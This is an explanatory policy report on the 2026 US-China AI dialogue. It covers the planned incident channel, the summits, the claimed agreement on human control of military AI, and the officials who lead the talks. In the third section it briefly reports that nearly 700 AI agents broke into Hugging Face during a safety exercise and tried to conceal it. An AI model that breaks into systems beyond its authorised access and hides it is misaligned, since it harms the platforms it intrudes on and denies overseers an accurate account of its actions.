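Accounts of the next few months differ. Yeni Şafak's *US-China trade negotiators meet ahead of summit* reported that the dialogue had run for several months, separately from the countries' economic talks and without published results. But according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, China's commerce ministry said the first session took place during trade talks in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. Any earlier contacts may have been informal.

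After Xi visited Washington later that week, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. It also announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Bessent had proposed that the two governments notify each other of incidents that affected national security. He also wanted them to agree on the main dangers, and in *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months* he gave uncontrollable agents and non-state hackers as examples.

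Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two sides had not explained which incidents they would report or how much they would disclose. One possible example was a recent incident in which nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide what they had done.

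Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, described the channel's requirements in *US, China plan AI incident channel*, an article from VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. Each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and each would need technical staff to judge how serious an incident was. Commerce's abandoned reporting rule for developers was not mainly about accidents.

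Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected the two governments to concentrate on incidents that caused serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson thought both countries' leaders should hear quickly about an incident affecting the control of nuclear weapons. A channel could be useful in such a case even if the two governments agreed on nothing else, because the victim might otherwise mistake an accident for an attack.

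Trump limited the scope of the talks. On the morning of the summit he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Afterwards he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open up American AI to China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Exchanging warnings about accidents is compatible with both positions, but joint tests of unreleased models would be hard to reconcile with his refusal to open up American AI to China.

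### The Shenzhen meeting

Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Xi called for closer communication on AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control, while Trump wanted more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence", according to the Chinese account in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026).

The next day, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. No written statement released after the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The evidence for this agreement is therefore weaker than for the 2024 nuclear statement, which the White House published.

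Bessent was also inconsistent about what the agreement covered. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quoted him referring to "any military decisions" at one point and "no major military operation" at another. The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the second might cover only the order to start an offensive. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would verify compliance.

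It is also unclear whether officials held the separate dialogue session planned for November, or whether the presidents' meeting took its place.

### Who leads the talks now

The Treasury leads the American side. A senior official described Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, as "the point guys on China" (Curi and Caputo 2026, *Scoop*). Bessent's Chinese counterpart is He Lifeng, the vice premier who leads China's trade negotiations, and the AI dialogue is formally part of those negotiations. In 2024, security officials and diplomats led for the United States and a diplomat led for China. Both governments have since given the subject to economic officials.

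Neither government has announced a leading role for State. Commerce has a larger part in AI diplomacy elsewhere, since Secretary Howard Lutnick led discussions on AI at a September meeting of the G20 group of large economies. On China, its main contribution is still the export controls. The restrictions it announced on 16 November covered chips in data centres outside China, where Chinese companies had been able to rent computing power without buying the chips.

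Putting AI under the trade talks could help, because Bessent and He meet regularly and have the authority to make deals, but it also risks making AI safety something to bargain with. Roytburg reported that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests for the September summit. Greer said that export controls were not on the agenda when the two sides discussed AI, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*, but this does little to separate the two subjects when the same people negotiate both. Bessent has also acknowledged differences with Lutnick over chip restrictions, though he played them down after the Shenzhen meeting.

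There is no public sign that CAISI takes part in the talks. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). CAISI already does this kind of testing, so it would be the obvious body to send. The NSA now leads on measuring models' cyber abilities, but an intelligence agency is unlikely to explain its methods to China. Triolo suggested that existing AI safety institutions could house the technical staff for the incident channel, but neither government has announced who will run it.
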